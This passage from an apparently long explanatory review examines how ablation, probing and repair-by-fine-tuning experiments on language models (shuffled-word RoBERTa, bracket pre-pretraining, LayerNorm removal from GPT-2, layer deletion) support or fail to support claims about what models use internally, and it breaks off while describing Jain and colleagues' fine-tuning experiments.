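Sinha and colleagues tested this by shuffling the fine-tuning examples as well and evaluating on normal sentences. Accuracy hardly fell on QNLI or on a set of duplicate questions from Quora. It fell noticeably on the other tasks, and PAWS was among those that depended most on word order. The shuffled model's 89.7% on PAWS is therefore no evidence that a model can recognise paraphrases without using word order. The model must have learned to use word order from the fine-tuning examples.

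Even if shuffling had removed all information about word order and fine-tuning had taught none, the shuffled model's score could show only that co-occurrence statistics are enough for a task, not that the ordinary model relies on them. The ordinary model may solve the same task in another way.

### Word order that survived the shuffling

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that the shuffled text still contained clues about order. RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces, so that "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before this split, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order, and the model could learn from them that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

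Sentence length provides a subtler clue. Some words are more common in short sentences, as "thank" is in "thank you", so a word gives some information about how near the end of the sentence is. To test this, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on two corpora that contained no real sentences and compared the models' position vectors. They found no pattern in the vectors when they drew all words from a single frequency list, but a pattern returned when they used one list for short sentences and another for long ones.

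They also trained simple probes on the original full-size models to predict which of two words in a normal sentence came first, given the words' hidden states. The probes were right about 81% of the time for the ordinary model, 65 to 72% for the model trained on shuffled words, and 50 to 53% for the model without position vectors. The researchers conclude that models trained on shuffled words contain substantial information about the original word order.

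This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any model with position vectors receives each word's position as input, and a probe may find it in the hidden states whether or not the model learned anything about English. The model without position vectors is a poor control because it never receives that information. A randomly initialised RoBERTa with position vectors would be a much better one. The small models are more convincing evidence, since their position vectors started out the same way and only their training text differed.

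Ravishankar and colleagues also gave the model without positions random position vectors just before fine-tuning. Its scores didn't improve, except on MNLI, where adding plain noise also helped slightly. Fine-tuning on these tasks apparently wasn't enough for a model to learn to use positions from scratch. The models pre-trained on shuffled words had already learned something about using positions, which probably made it much easier for them to learn what the order of English words means during fine-tuning.

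### Tasks that need more than the right words

Much of the dispute is about how much the tasks depend on word order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) found that randomly reordering the input lowered performance on nearly all the tasks in GLUE, the source of most of the tasks in the table. But performance fell little or not at all when a language model first put the shuffled words into their most likely order. For example, the words "dog", "bone", "ate", "the" and "the" leave little doubt about what ate what. Doing well on such examples requires some knowledge of likely word orders, but the actual order adds little information.

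Ravishankar and colleagues therefore tried harder tasks. Some of these require working out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names fit the context equally well, so the model has to identify who did the explaining. On WinoGrande, a large set of such problems with two options each, the ordinary model scored 62.9% and the model trained on shuffled words 55.7%. Guessing would score 50%, so shuffling removed more than half of the ordinary model's advantage over chance. On a smaller set of pronoun problems, the ordinary model scored 73.5% and the shuffled model 62.9%, about the same as the model without positions.

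Training on shuffled words lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points on six of the harder tasks, compared with 1.75 points on two others, where the results resembled those on GLUE. WinoGrande and another task with a large gap had been filtered to remove examples that models could solve with superficial cues. This supports the view that GLUE scores obscured the difference. Fine-tuning for these tasks also used examples in normal word order, but it didn't fully close the gap.

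A high GLUE score after fine-tuning does not show that a model learned syntax in pre-training, since a model with badly damaged grammar can score almost as well. But results on the pronoun problems and verb tests contradict the broader claim that word order hardly matters in pre-training. Nobody had intervened on ordinary RoBERTa to see what it uses, so the claim that it succeeds mainly through co-occurrence was never established.

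Later work on altered languages fits this more limited reading. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) found that irregular word order makes a language harder for models to learn, whereas reversing whole sentences makes little difference. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that large models can learn languages with heavily altered structure if the meaning can still be recovered. A model's success on such a language may therefore be better evidence of its capacity to learn than of the grammar it would have learned from ordinary text.

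### Grammar that remains after fine-tuning

Conversely, grammar can remain decodable in a model that may not need it for its task. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base separately on MNLI and on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are passages of an accompanying text. They trained probes for eight linguistic properties on the model before and after fine-tuning, on the context-free word vectors, and on a randomly initialised BERT. The table gives F1 scores for the four properties closest to syntax. F1 combines the share of correct labels that a probe finds with the share of its own labels that are correct.

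| Property | BERT before fine-tuning | Change after MNLI | Change after SQuAD | Word vectors alone | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −9.0 | −13.6 |
| Phrases | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | −24.1 | −12.9 |
| Dependency labels | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −15.6 | −18.2 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −13.6 | −15.0 |

Repeating fine-tuning with another random seed changed the scores by about 0.7 points, and Merchant and colleagues describe the effects of fine-tuning as comparable in size to this variation. This holds for most of the changes after MNLI, but the largest drop after SQuAD is about four times as big. All of these changes are small compared with the gap between BERT and either baseline. Most of the grammar that the probes could detect before fine-tuning was still detectable afterwards.

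Earlier studies had found that models fine-tuned on MNLI often rely on shortcuts, such as guessing that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. Merchant and colleagues therefore suggest that syntactic information remains available in these models even where they don't use it to answer. They didn't remove the information to check whether the answers depend on it, but their results mean that a model's failure to use syntax on a task isn't evidence that fine-tuning erased it.

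In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) investigated whether fine-tuning teaches a model grammar. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT to judge whether sentences are acceptable English. They then trained linear probes to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words had swapped places. When the probe read the hidden state of a special token at the start of the sentence, its accuracy in RoBERTa's upper layers was on average 5.4 points higher after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning thus seems to have taught the model syntax.

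When the probe instead read the average hidden state over all the tokens, the gain was only 1.7 points. Fine-tuning trains the model to answer from the first token, and in RoBERTa that token's attention became more spread out over the sentence in the last few layers. So fine-tuning seems to have moved information to the first token, which the original probe read. The other two models showed the same pattern.

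Fine-tuning on film reviews had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy on swapped words in RoBERTa's upper layers by 7.2 points for the first token and by 4.9 for the average of the tokens. The model may have lost information about word order that it no longer needed, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Mosbach and colleagues say that their experiments can't distinguish the two. In a later summary, *Analyzing Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Language Models*, Mosbach concludes that there is no straightforward causal relationship between the linguistic information a model encodes and its performance on tasks.

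Probe scores can still be statistically related to performance after fine-tuning. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) used three probe results at a time to predict how well 25 models would do on each of six GLUE tasks. The prediction error was 42 to 81% lower than with random numbers in place of the probe results. But for each task, the researchers tried every combination of three results from probes for seven properties at twelve layers, about 95,000 combinations, and reported the best. Twenty of the models were copies of four others, damaged by further training on scrambled text, and such damage can lower both probe scores and GLUE scores without one causing the other.

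### Training on brackets before English

Sinha and colleagues removed structure from the training data and looked at the final score. Newer work adds structure in a form that can be traced. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained models on artificial languages made of brackets, a stage they call *pre-pretraining*, and then on ordinary web text.

The simplest of these languages contains one kind of bracket. A string such as "(())" belongs to it if every bracket that opens later closes. To check this, one can define

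depth(i) = opening brackets up to position i − closing brackets up to position i.

The depth must never fall below zero and must end at zero. The language that worked best, *k-Shuffle Dyck*, has k kinds of bracket and applies this rule to each kind separately, so pairs can cross, as in "([{])}". A related language, *k-Dyck*, requires pairs to nest, as in "([{}])". Both languages link distant symbols, somewhat as a sentence links a subject to its verb. Hu and colleagues expected crossing brackets to work better because a transformer can check them with one counter per kind of bracket, and theory suggests that transformers learn such computations more reliably.

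The main experiments used a model with 160 million parameters, trained on about 665 million tokens of English. Training on crossing brackets for 500 steps improved its later predictions of English more than 500 additional steps on English did. The same number of steps on random strings made those predictions worse, so extra training alone does not explain the benefit.

They also built imitation bracket corpora that preserved how often single brackets, pairs or triples occurred but ignored the rule. These were less useful than the real corpus, though imitations that preserved the frequencies of longer sequences came closer. This comparison distinguishes the effect of structure from that of co-occurrence better than a GLUE score does, because fine-tuning on a task could not have supplied the missing rule.

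Their explanation is less certain for grammar. Training on any of the four artificial languages they tested raised accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs, including one that just repeats a string, as in "123123". That language has no nested structure, and training on it made predictions of English worse. Some of the improvement in grammar must therefore have another cause.

A model with 1 billion parameters needed 1.10 billion tokens, including brackets, to reach the loss that otherwise took 1.63 billion, a saving of 33%. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that the final loss fell by only about 0.6%. Late in training, the loss falls so slowly that even a small difference takes many tokens to make up. The paper also reports that a better-tuned baseline, trained only on natural language, closed the gap.

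Replications also give reason for caution about grammar. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that training on bracket languages before English and five other European languages doesn't always help. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared crossing brackets with a control on a range of grammar tests, and most of the differences were no larger than the spread in the results.

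### What ablation adds to the transfer score

A lower loss on English shows that bracket training helped, but not that the model still uses anything it learned from brackets. The first stage may only have left the weights at a scale that made English quicker to learn. The comparison with random strings makes this less likely, but training on random strings could have left the weights in a worse state than training on brackets did.

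Hu and colleagues therefore tested whether particular attention heads carried over. After the bracket stage, they searched for the half of the heads that best preserved the model's bracket predictions. They then trained the whole model on English as usual. Finally, they kept only the chosen heads and replaced the output of each other head with its average. For comparison, they also tried keeping random halves and the half they had not chosen.

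The model predicted English better and scored higher on BLiMP with the chosen heads than with either alternative (p well below 0.001). It did worse than the intact model, so the other heads mattered too. The researchers chose the heads using only brackets, so they could not have picked them for being good at English. They also did not train the model after the ablation, so it could not learn to replace the removed heads.

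This is much better evidence of reuse than the transfer score, but it doesn't fully establish that the heads use the same mechanism for grammar as for matching brackets. Some heads may be important for almost any text, for instance because they pass on information about neighbouring tokens. The search would select these heads for brackets, and removing them would also hurt performance on English. One could check this by training on random strings, selecting heads in the same way, and testing whether they are also unusually important for English.

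Keeping only the chosen heads reduced accuracy on word forms more than on syntax and meaning. This is some evidence that the heads are specialized, since one would expect this result if training on brackets teaches sentence structure. But bracket training had also improved accuracy on word forms, so at least part of its benefit lies outside those heads.

Other experiments also suggest that attention heads are only part of the explanation. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) studied heads that specialise in grammatical links, such as the one from a verb to its subject. Disrupting these heads affected syntactic predictions more than disrupting random heads, but only on one of two measures. Syntactic information also remained available through other pathways.

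Researchers have also changed models' weights between the two stages of training. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trained models on patterns generated by simple rules on a grid, then reset different parts of the model to random weights. Resetting attention harmed later learning the most. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) used other artificial data and found the opposite for natural language, where carrying over only the parts of each layer that process tokens separately helped more than carrying over only attention. These experiments test which parts from the first stage help the model learn in the second, whereas Hu and colleagues' ablation tests which parts the model depends on once training is finished.

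The two can differ, especially if *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* is right that models gradually lose what they learned from artificial data once they start training on natural language. Hu and colleagues ran their ablation after fairly little English training. Repeating it at intervals during a much longer run would show whether the chosen heads remain more important than random ones.

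## Removing normalisation and whole layers, then repairing by fine-tuning

Sinha and colleagues changed the text that a model learned from. Other researchers start with a finished model, take a part out, and fine-tune what is left until it works again. If the repaired model scores about as well as the original, it is tempting to conclude that the part didn't matter. But people use such a score to support three different claims:

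- A model without the part can do the task.
- The original model did not need the part.
- The repaired model does the task in the same way as the original.

The score after fine-tuning shows that a model without the part can do the task. It is much weaker evidence that the original model didn't need the part, or that the repaired model works like the original, because fine-tuning changed the model. The first claim has to be tested by removing the part and measuring performance before any further training, and the second by comparing what happens inside the two models.

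### What LayerNorm does

Nearly every transformer contains *LayerNorm* or a close variant of it. Developers use it because training tends to become unstable without it. LayerNorm rescales a hidden state just before another part of the model reads it. That part may be attention or the *MLP*, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. For a hidden state x with H numbers, it computes

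LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β, with μ = (1/H) Σ xₕ and σ = √((1/H) Σ (xₕ − μ)² + ε).

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of its input numbers from each one, then divides by their standard deviation, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero. It then multiplies each number by a trained weight from γ and adds another from β.

If we ignore γ, β and ε, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 1, 5, 5) into (−1, −1, 1, 1), since the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. It turns (10, 10, 50, 50) into the same vector, so the output carries no information about how large the hidden state was.

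The division by σ makes a model's internals harder to study. Researchers can merge the other normalisation steps into the neighbouring weights, but not this one, because σ differs from token to token and depends on every number in the hidden state. So how much one attention head contributes to the final answer depends on what all the other heads and MLPs have added to the hidden state.

### Taking it out one block at a time

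Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed this step from all four sizes of GPT-2, which have from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced σ with a fixed number:

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ̄ + β.

Here σ̄ is the average of σ over many tokens, computed at removal and then kept fixed. With a fixed divisor of 2, the vector (1, 1, 5, 5) becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1), while (10, 10, 50, 50) becomes (−10, −10, 10, 10), which is ten times larger. The replacement therefore works well only if hidden states are all about the same size. In GPT-2 most of them are, but the first token of a text and the markers that separate texts have much larger hidden states.

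Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried making this change everywhere at once in the smallest GPT-2, and fine-tuning couldn't repair the model. Its *loss*, the average negative log-probability it gives to the actual next token, either became undefined or stayed far above 20. That is much worse than guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of about 10.8. When Heimersheim froze the divisors gradually, the loss still jumped, sometimes to about 20, but the model recovered.

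Baroni and colleagues followed the same approach with a more careful schedule. They first replaced the LayerNorm before each layer's MLP, starting from the bottom of the model. They then replaced the LayerNorm before attention in two stages, one for calculating which positions a head attends to and one for calculating what information it carries, and finally replaced the LayerNorm before the output. GPT-2 Small needed 37 removals, made two or three training steps apart between steps 20 and 104. Training continued to step 300, or about 157 million tokens. GPT-2 XL needed 145 removals and about 413 million tokens.

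They also added an *auxiliary loss*, a penalty on hidden states whose size differs from the usual one:

L_aux = λ × average of (σ − σ̂)² over all tokens.

The target σ̂ is the average σ over tokens other than first tokens and separators, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty applies only to the hidden states that reach the final LayerNorm. An earlier version of the method without this penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models.

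Baroni and colleagues also trained a control model of each size for the same number of steps and at the same learning rates, but they kept its LayerNorm and used no auxiliary loss.

### The effect on loss

The table gives each model's loss, where lower is better. The fine-tuning used OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's original training text. The Pile is more varied and includes code and court documents. The filtered version leaves out every sequence containing a token that never occurs in OpenWebText.

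| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
| Small, fine-tuned control | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
| Small, LayerNorm removed | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |
| Medium, original | 2.815 | 2.516 | 2.539 |
| Medium, fine-tuned control | 2.739 | 2.575 | 2.572 |
| Medium, LayerNorm removed | 2.764 | 2.658 | 2.635 |
| Large, original | 2.662 | 2.532 | 2.435 |
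| Large, fine-tuned control | 2.624 | 2.623 | 2.507 |
| Large, LayerNorm removed | 2.638 | 2.750 | 2.516 |
| XL, original | 2.557 | 2.444 | 2.374 |
| XL, fine-tuned control | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| XL, LayerNorm removed | 2.505 | 130.220 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, every model without LayerNorm did better than the original GPT-2 of the same size because it had been trained further on that dataset. The controls improved more. Compared with the controls, removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.067, 0.025, 0.014 and 0.025, from the smallest model to the largest. The models without LayerNorm therefore gave the actual next token a probability 1.4 to 6.5% lower, as a geometric average.

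Whether that increase is small depends on the comparison. Heimersheim estimated that shrinking the smallest GPT-2 from 117 to 93 million parameters would produce a similar increase, of 0.05. He called it significant by the standards of modern models and didn't expect any company to drop LayerNorm from a product. Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

The XL model's loss of 130 on the unfiltered Pile was caused by three sequences out of 10,000. In each one, the predictions first went badly wrong at a form feed, a tab or a line break, in a combination that the fine-tuning text didn't contain. The loss on single tokens in these sequences reached 5 million. On typical text the model came close to the original, with a median loss of 1.09 compared with 1.01.

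A GPT-2 with LayerNorm could not fail this badly, because LayerNorm scales down the final hidden state, however large, before the model computes a score for each possible next token. With a fixed divisor, an unusually large hidden state produces unusually large scores, and the model can assign nearly all the probability to a wrong token. The extra training did not cause the failure, since the fine-tuned XL control had a loss of 2.467 on the same data.

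### Did GPT-2 need LayerNorm?

From the small increase in loss, Baroni and colleagues infer that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Their results do show that a model of GPT-2's size can predict ordinary text about as well without it. As further support, they cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), who replaced normalisation with a simple S-shaped function and still got working language models. But that function limits the size of its output, so it keeps the protection that the XL model lost.

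But recovery after fine-tuning is not enough to show that LayerNorm played no substantial role in the original model. Someone who breaks their right arm can learn to write with their left hand, even if they had always used their right. When Heimersheim froze every divisor in GPT-2 Small, the model stopped working, so LayerNorm was necessary in the ordinary sense of ablation. Heimersheim acknowledges this in a footnote, but takes the relatively easy recovery as a sign that the LayerNorm layers don't matter much.

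The breakdown probably came partly from a mismatch of scale. GPT-2's weights were trained with LayerNorm, which kept their inputs at a standard size, so changing that size would break the model even if σ carried no useful information. But keeping inputs at a standard size is itself one of LayerNorm's functions, and Baroni and colleagues' measurements suggest that the repaired models do this another way.

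They measured the length of the first token's hidden state in GPT-2 Medium. In the original and the control, it grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer and ends up nearly ten times as long as those of other tokens. In the model without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The auxiliary loss rewards this, but they saw the same change in runs without it. Fine-tuning apparently adjusted the other weights to keep hidden states at a similar length, so a fixed divisor worked well enough except on the three unusual sequences.

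So the good loss is consistent with LayerNorm having done something important that other parts can learn to do on familiar text.

### Neurons that keep their weights and lose their function

The new models also differ from the originals in how the confidence of their predictions is set. GPT-2 has a few *confidence neurons* in its last MLP. Each adds a large vector to the hidden state, in a direction that has almost no effect on which token scores highest. This makes the hidden state larger, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger σ and all the token scores shrink together.

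Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 2, which the model turns into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the neuron doubles σ, the scores become 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. This lowers the model's confidence without changing the order of the tokens, which the neuron can't do when the divisor is fixed.

Baroni and colleagues used the weights to identify the same three leading confidence neurons in all three versions of GPT-2 Medium, then ablated each neuron by fixing it at its average value. In the original model, this lowered the *entropy* of the output (how evenly the model spreads its probability) by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the control and absent in the model without LayerNorm. Comparing only the weights would have missed this difference.

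The repaired GPT-2 Medium gave more confident output than the original, with an entropy of 2.53 rather than 2.86. Fine-tuning alone may account for some of this drop. In GPT-2 XL, entropy fell from 2.396 to 2.381 after LayerNorm was removed, but it fell further, to 2.358, in the control that was only fine-tuned. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the three leading confidence neurons in the control lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm. A difference in loss of about 0.06 remained, so losing these neurons can explain only part of what changed.

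Baroni and colleagues also measured *calibration error*, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For GPT-2 Medium, they report 0.0019 for the original model and 0.034 after removal. The 0.0019 must be wrong, because its printed confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020. The intended value is probably 0.019, which is close to the 0.022 they report for the original XL model. Removal would then have made calibration error about 1.8 times as large, rather than the 18 times calculated from the printed figures.

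Attention changed too. In many transformers, a large share of heads give much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an *attention sink*. This may limit how much information the model mixes between tokens. Baroni and colleagues counted a head as a sink if the first token received at least 30% of its attention. The share of such heads fell from 55.3% in the original model to 45.3% after removal. Most of the sinks remained, even though the first token's hidden state was a fraction of its former length.

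These differences suggest that the repaired models don't work exactly as the originals did. Baroni and colleagues offer the repaired models as stand-ins for the originals but advise caution because the internals are similar but not identical. Heimersheim wrote that nobody knew whether findings about the repaired model would transfer to the original.

Some measurements become exact in the new models. To estimate how much an attention head directly adds to a token's score, researchers usually assume that σ would stay the same if the head were missing. In the original GPT-2 Small, the error from this assumption averaged 49% of the true effect. Without LayerNorm the error is zero, because σ is constant. But the exact measurement describes the repaired model, not the original. The 49% error is also a reason to doubt Heimersheim's suggestion that treating σ as fixed in ordinary models probably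 hides nothing important.

Baroni and colleagues also tested *attribution patching*, a fast approximation to activation patching that is often inaccurate. People had blamed LayerNorm for its errors. Across 480 prompts, the approximation was no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm than in the fine-tuned control, although removing LayerNorm should have reduced the errors if it was their main cause. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the transformer's other nonlinear steps are responsible.

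### Deleting whole layers

A layer contains far more weights than a LayerNorm, but some models can lose many layers before they need any repair. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, explain this by the way transformers pass hidden states along. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what it received:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ).

If the update is small, skipping the layer gives the next one nearly the same input as before. To find a good block of n consecutive layers to delete, they ran the model on some text and measured the angle between the hidden state entering the block and the one leaving it:

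d = (1/π) arccos( xₗ · xₗ₊ₙ / (‖xₗ‖ ‖xₗ₊ₙ‖) ).

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. They deleted the block with the smallest average distance, which was usually deep in the model but did not include the last layer. Then they repaired (“healed”) the model by training an adapter on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

They tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. As they deleted more layers, accuracy stayed almost level and then dropped suddenly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after they had deleted about 45 to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, showed the same pattern.

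Repair made only a modest difference to these scores, unlike in the LayerNorm case. Llama-2-70B answered exam questions about as well with a large block of layers missing and no further training. This shows, as a score after repair could not, that the model did not need those layers for that task.

As with any ablation, the deleted layers may still have contained knowledge that the remaining layers also contain. Gromov and colleagues leave open whether models store knowledge in particular layers. They conclude only that either pre-training makes poor use of the deeper layers or the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge.

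Without repair, the loss on web text rose sharply at about the same point as MMLU accuracy collapsed. With repair, it rose slowly and steadily, with no jump at that point. So some repaired models predicted web text quite well, which the repair had directly trained them to do, but could only guess on exam questions. This fits Gromov and colleagues' view that the repair reconnects the layers on either side of the gap and teaches the model little that is new. It also means that a low loss on text after repair doesn't guarantee that other abilities survived.

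### Do the deep layers do the reasoning?

Removing any number of layers made Llama-2-70B worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Gromov and colleagues thought the deep layers might be important for reasoning, or might matter whenever the model has to write many tokens before it answers. To test which, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy stayed level as before, which they take as initial evidence that deep layers are useful for reasoning in particular.

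This evidence is weaker than it looks. The intact model's MMLU score fell from about 69% to 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, so there was less accuracy to lose. HellaSwag is an odd test of reasoning because models usually answer it by comparing the probabilities of the possible continuations. The decline on HellaSwag may therefore just be the same damage to text prediction that appeared in the loss.

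The choice of layers to remove also matters, because a layer that barely changes the direction of the hidden state can still be essential. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer with perfect accuracy can be built so that removing the layer that changes the hidden state least makes every answer wrong. Later layers amplify the tiny change that layer makes.

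Something similar happens in real models. Layer 16 of OLMo looks unimportant by the angle measure, but deleting it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues measured the correlation between how much a layer turns the hidden state and how much its removal changes accuracy, using the 28 middle layers of three models. It was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The angle measure gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Exact rank is a strict test, since a random order of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time and being out by one place is hardly a serious error. The researchers count 53.6% of the cases as substantial errors.

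Their alternative is to delete each layer in turn and calculate its *relevance*. This is Barez and colleagues' necessity score, calculated after subtracting chance accuracy from the accuracy of both the damaged and the full model. If accuracy without the layer is below chance, it is treated as chance. A layer's relevance depended heavily on the task. Deleting one layer of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a coding one. Deleting one layer of Mistral raised accuracy on the mathematics dataset by about 25%. Relevance also depended on which other layers remained.

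Hinostroza and colleagues then repeated the reasoning experiment on Llama-3-8B. They deleted one layer at a time, each time choosing the layer whose removal did the least harm to performance on the task's training questions. With 22% of the layers gone, the model scored over 75% on HellaSwag, compared with 79% for the full model. Deleting two layers hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K. When they chose layers by angle instead, both scores fell early, as in the original study.

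Using labelled questions to choose which layers to remove could in principle leak answers, as a trained prompt can, but the choice can carry at most 22 bits. Removing 22% of the layers means removing about seven of 32, and there are only about 3.4 million ways to choose seven. Twenty-two bits are far too few to encode the answers to thousands of HellaSwag questions. So the intact model can do without a fair number of its layers on this task, though not the ones the angle measure picks.

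That undermines the idea that reasoning tasks need every layer, but two deletions are too few to show that deep layers are useless for reasoning. The two studies also used very different models, one with almost nine times as many parameters as the other. Nobody has settled whether the steep decline on GSM8K is due to depth, to mathematics, or to the fact that a single mistake can make the final answer wrong.

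The comparison also suggests that some newer models have fewer redundant layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues used the angle measure to choose a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers and removed them without fine-tuning afterwards, its MMLU score fell from 65% to 44%. Llama 2 models lost very little when the same fraction was removed. The two methods differ in detail, but the result fits Gromov and colleagues' suspicion that small models with a lot of training for their size would have less redundancy. Choosing the layers by accuracy instead kept Llama-3-8B's score at 63%, so even in this model most of the drop came from removing the wrong layers.

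### How repair hides the choice of layers

Gromov and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that ignores angles and deletes the deepest layers except the last. Without repair, this quickly reduced Llama-2-70B to nearly random guessing on MMLU and BoolQ. After repair, the model did about as well as one whose layers had been chosen by angle. Testing only repaired models would have given them no sign that the original depended much more on one set of layers than on the other.

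Hinostroza and colleagues compared deleting layers at random with choosing them by accuracy or by angle. They scored the repaired models on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With a quarter of the layers gone, models scored 60.5 when layers were chosen by accuracy and 59.6 when chosen by angle, and random deletion was competitive with both. With half gone, the scores were 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for angle and 20.5 for random deletion. With three quarters gone, no method scored above 12.2. They used the test questions to pick the best stage of each repair, which makes all these scores a little too high but shouldn't favour any one method.

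Deleting layers at random is the appropriate control here. A good score after deleting a quarter of a model's layers and repairing it doesn't show which layers were unimportant, because deleting a random quarter, which will usually include layers the model relied on, gives about the same score after repair. When half the layers are deleted, the choice of layers makes a large difference even after repair, so a good score is more informative about which layers the model could do without.

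### Training from partly random layers

Repair could work because the surviving layers still contain most of what the task requires, or because fine-tuning can teach the task almost from nothing. Experiments by Fadlon and Bar (2026), in *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?*, help to separate these explanations. They kept the original weights in the lowest layers of two models with about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B. They replaced the weights in all higher layers with random numbers of the same typical size, then fine-tuned each model on a task. They varied the number of layers they kept to see how much each one contributed to the final score.

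Five of the tasks used tables converted into text. For example, a prompt listed a patient's age, cholesterol and other measurements and asked whether the patient had heart disease. After fine-tuning on all the data, models that started with random weights in every layer did about as well on these tasks as fully pre-trained ones. Keeping the first one or two pre-trained layers gave whatever benefit pre-training had. Even a model cut down to a single layer did about as well as the full one.

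The other three tasks were about the meaning of sentences, such as whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Random models stayed well behind pre-trained ones on these, even with nearly 550,000 training examples for one task. Accuracy rose gradually with each pre-trained layer that Fadlon and Bar kept, though it levelled off early on a question-classification task.

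So the same kind of fine-tuning can restore full performance on one task and not on another. A damaged model's recovery on the heart disease question is almost no evidence about its pre-trained layers, because a model with layers of random numbers recovers too. But a full recovery on the sentence tasks would be decent evidence that useful pre-trained structure had survived.

The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. On tabular data, pre-training helped most with 128 to 512 examples, and the advantage nearly disappeared above about 1,000. A repair that takes little fine-tuning is therefore better evidence about the model's internal structure than one that takes a lot, just as a small probe is better evidence than a large one.

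Two details affect how far to trust the comparison. Fadlon and Bar kept the pre-trained word vectors and output weights, so even their fully random models started with some information about words. They also tried two fine-tuning methods on the fully pre-trained models and reported the better result, but used only one method on the random models. This favours pre-training, so the ties on tables are more convincing and the gaps on sentence tasks slightly less so.

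Fadlon and Bar's models also had much more opportunity to learn their tasks than the repaired models in the deletion experiments, because Fadlon and Bar updated all the weights on labelled examples of the task, whereas Gromov and colleagues trained only an adapter on web text. A closer control for layer deletion would replace the deleted layers with random ones and train the same adapter on the same text. If that model did as well as the one with the layers missing, it would show that the repair can compensate for an actively harmful block, and a good score would be even weaker evidence about what the original block did.

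A randomly initialised GPT-2 Small would almost certainly not reach a loss of 3.08 after training on 157 million tokens, so the model without LayerNorm must have kept most of what it learned in pre-training. This is compatible with the changes that Baroni and colleagues found, because a model can keep nearly all its knowledge of English and use a different method to set the confidence of its predictions.

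## Abilities that return after a little training

A model that seems unable to do something may be able to do it after a few training steps. People often take this as evidence that the ability was already in the weights, but a model can also learn some things quickly from scratch. The conclusion therefore depends on how long a model that never had the ability would take to learn it. For most language models, nobody knows how long that would take, or even which abilities they had to begin with.

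### Models with known abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by choosing which abilities their models had. They built some models without training, using a tool called Tracr that turns a short program, such as one that counts how often a letter appears, into the weights of a transformer. They trained other small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar. Each string started with symbols that specified a task and ended with the answer.

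In the main experiment, the model learned several tasks, including counting letters. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples involved counting a's and 0.1% involved counting b's. In another, the shares were 50% and 30%. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count only b's. In some of the fine-tuning sets, every string had exactly one more b than a's, so the model could get the right answer either by counting b's or by counting a's and adding 1.

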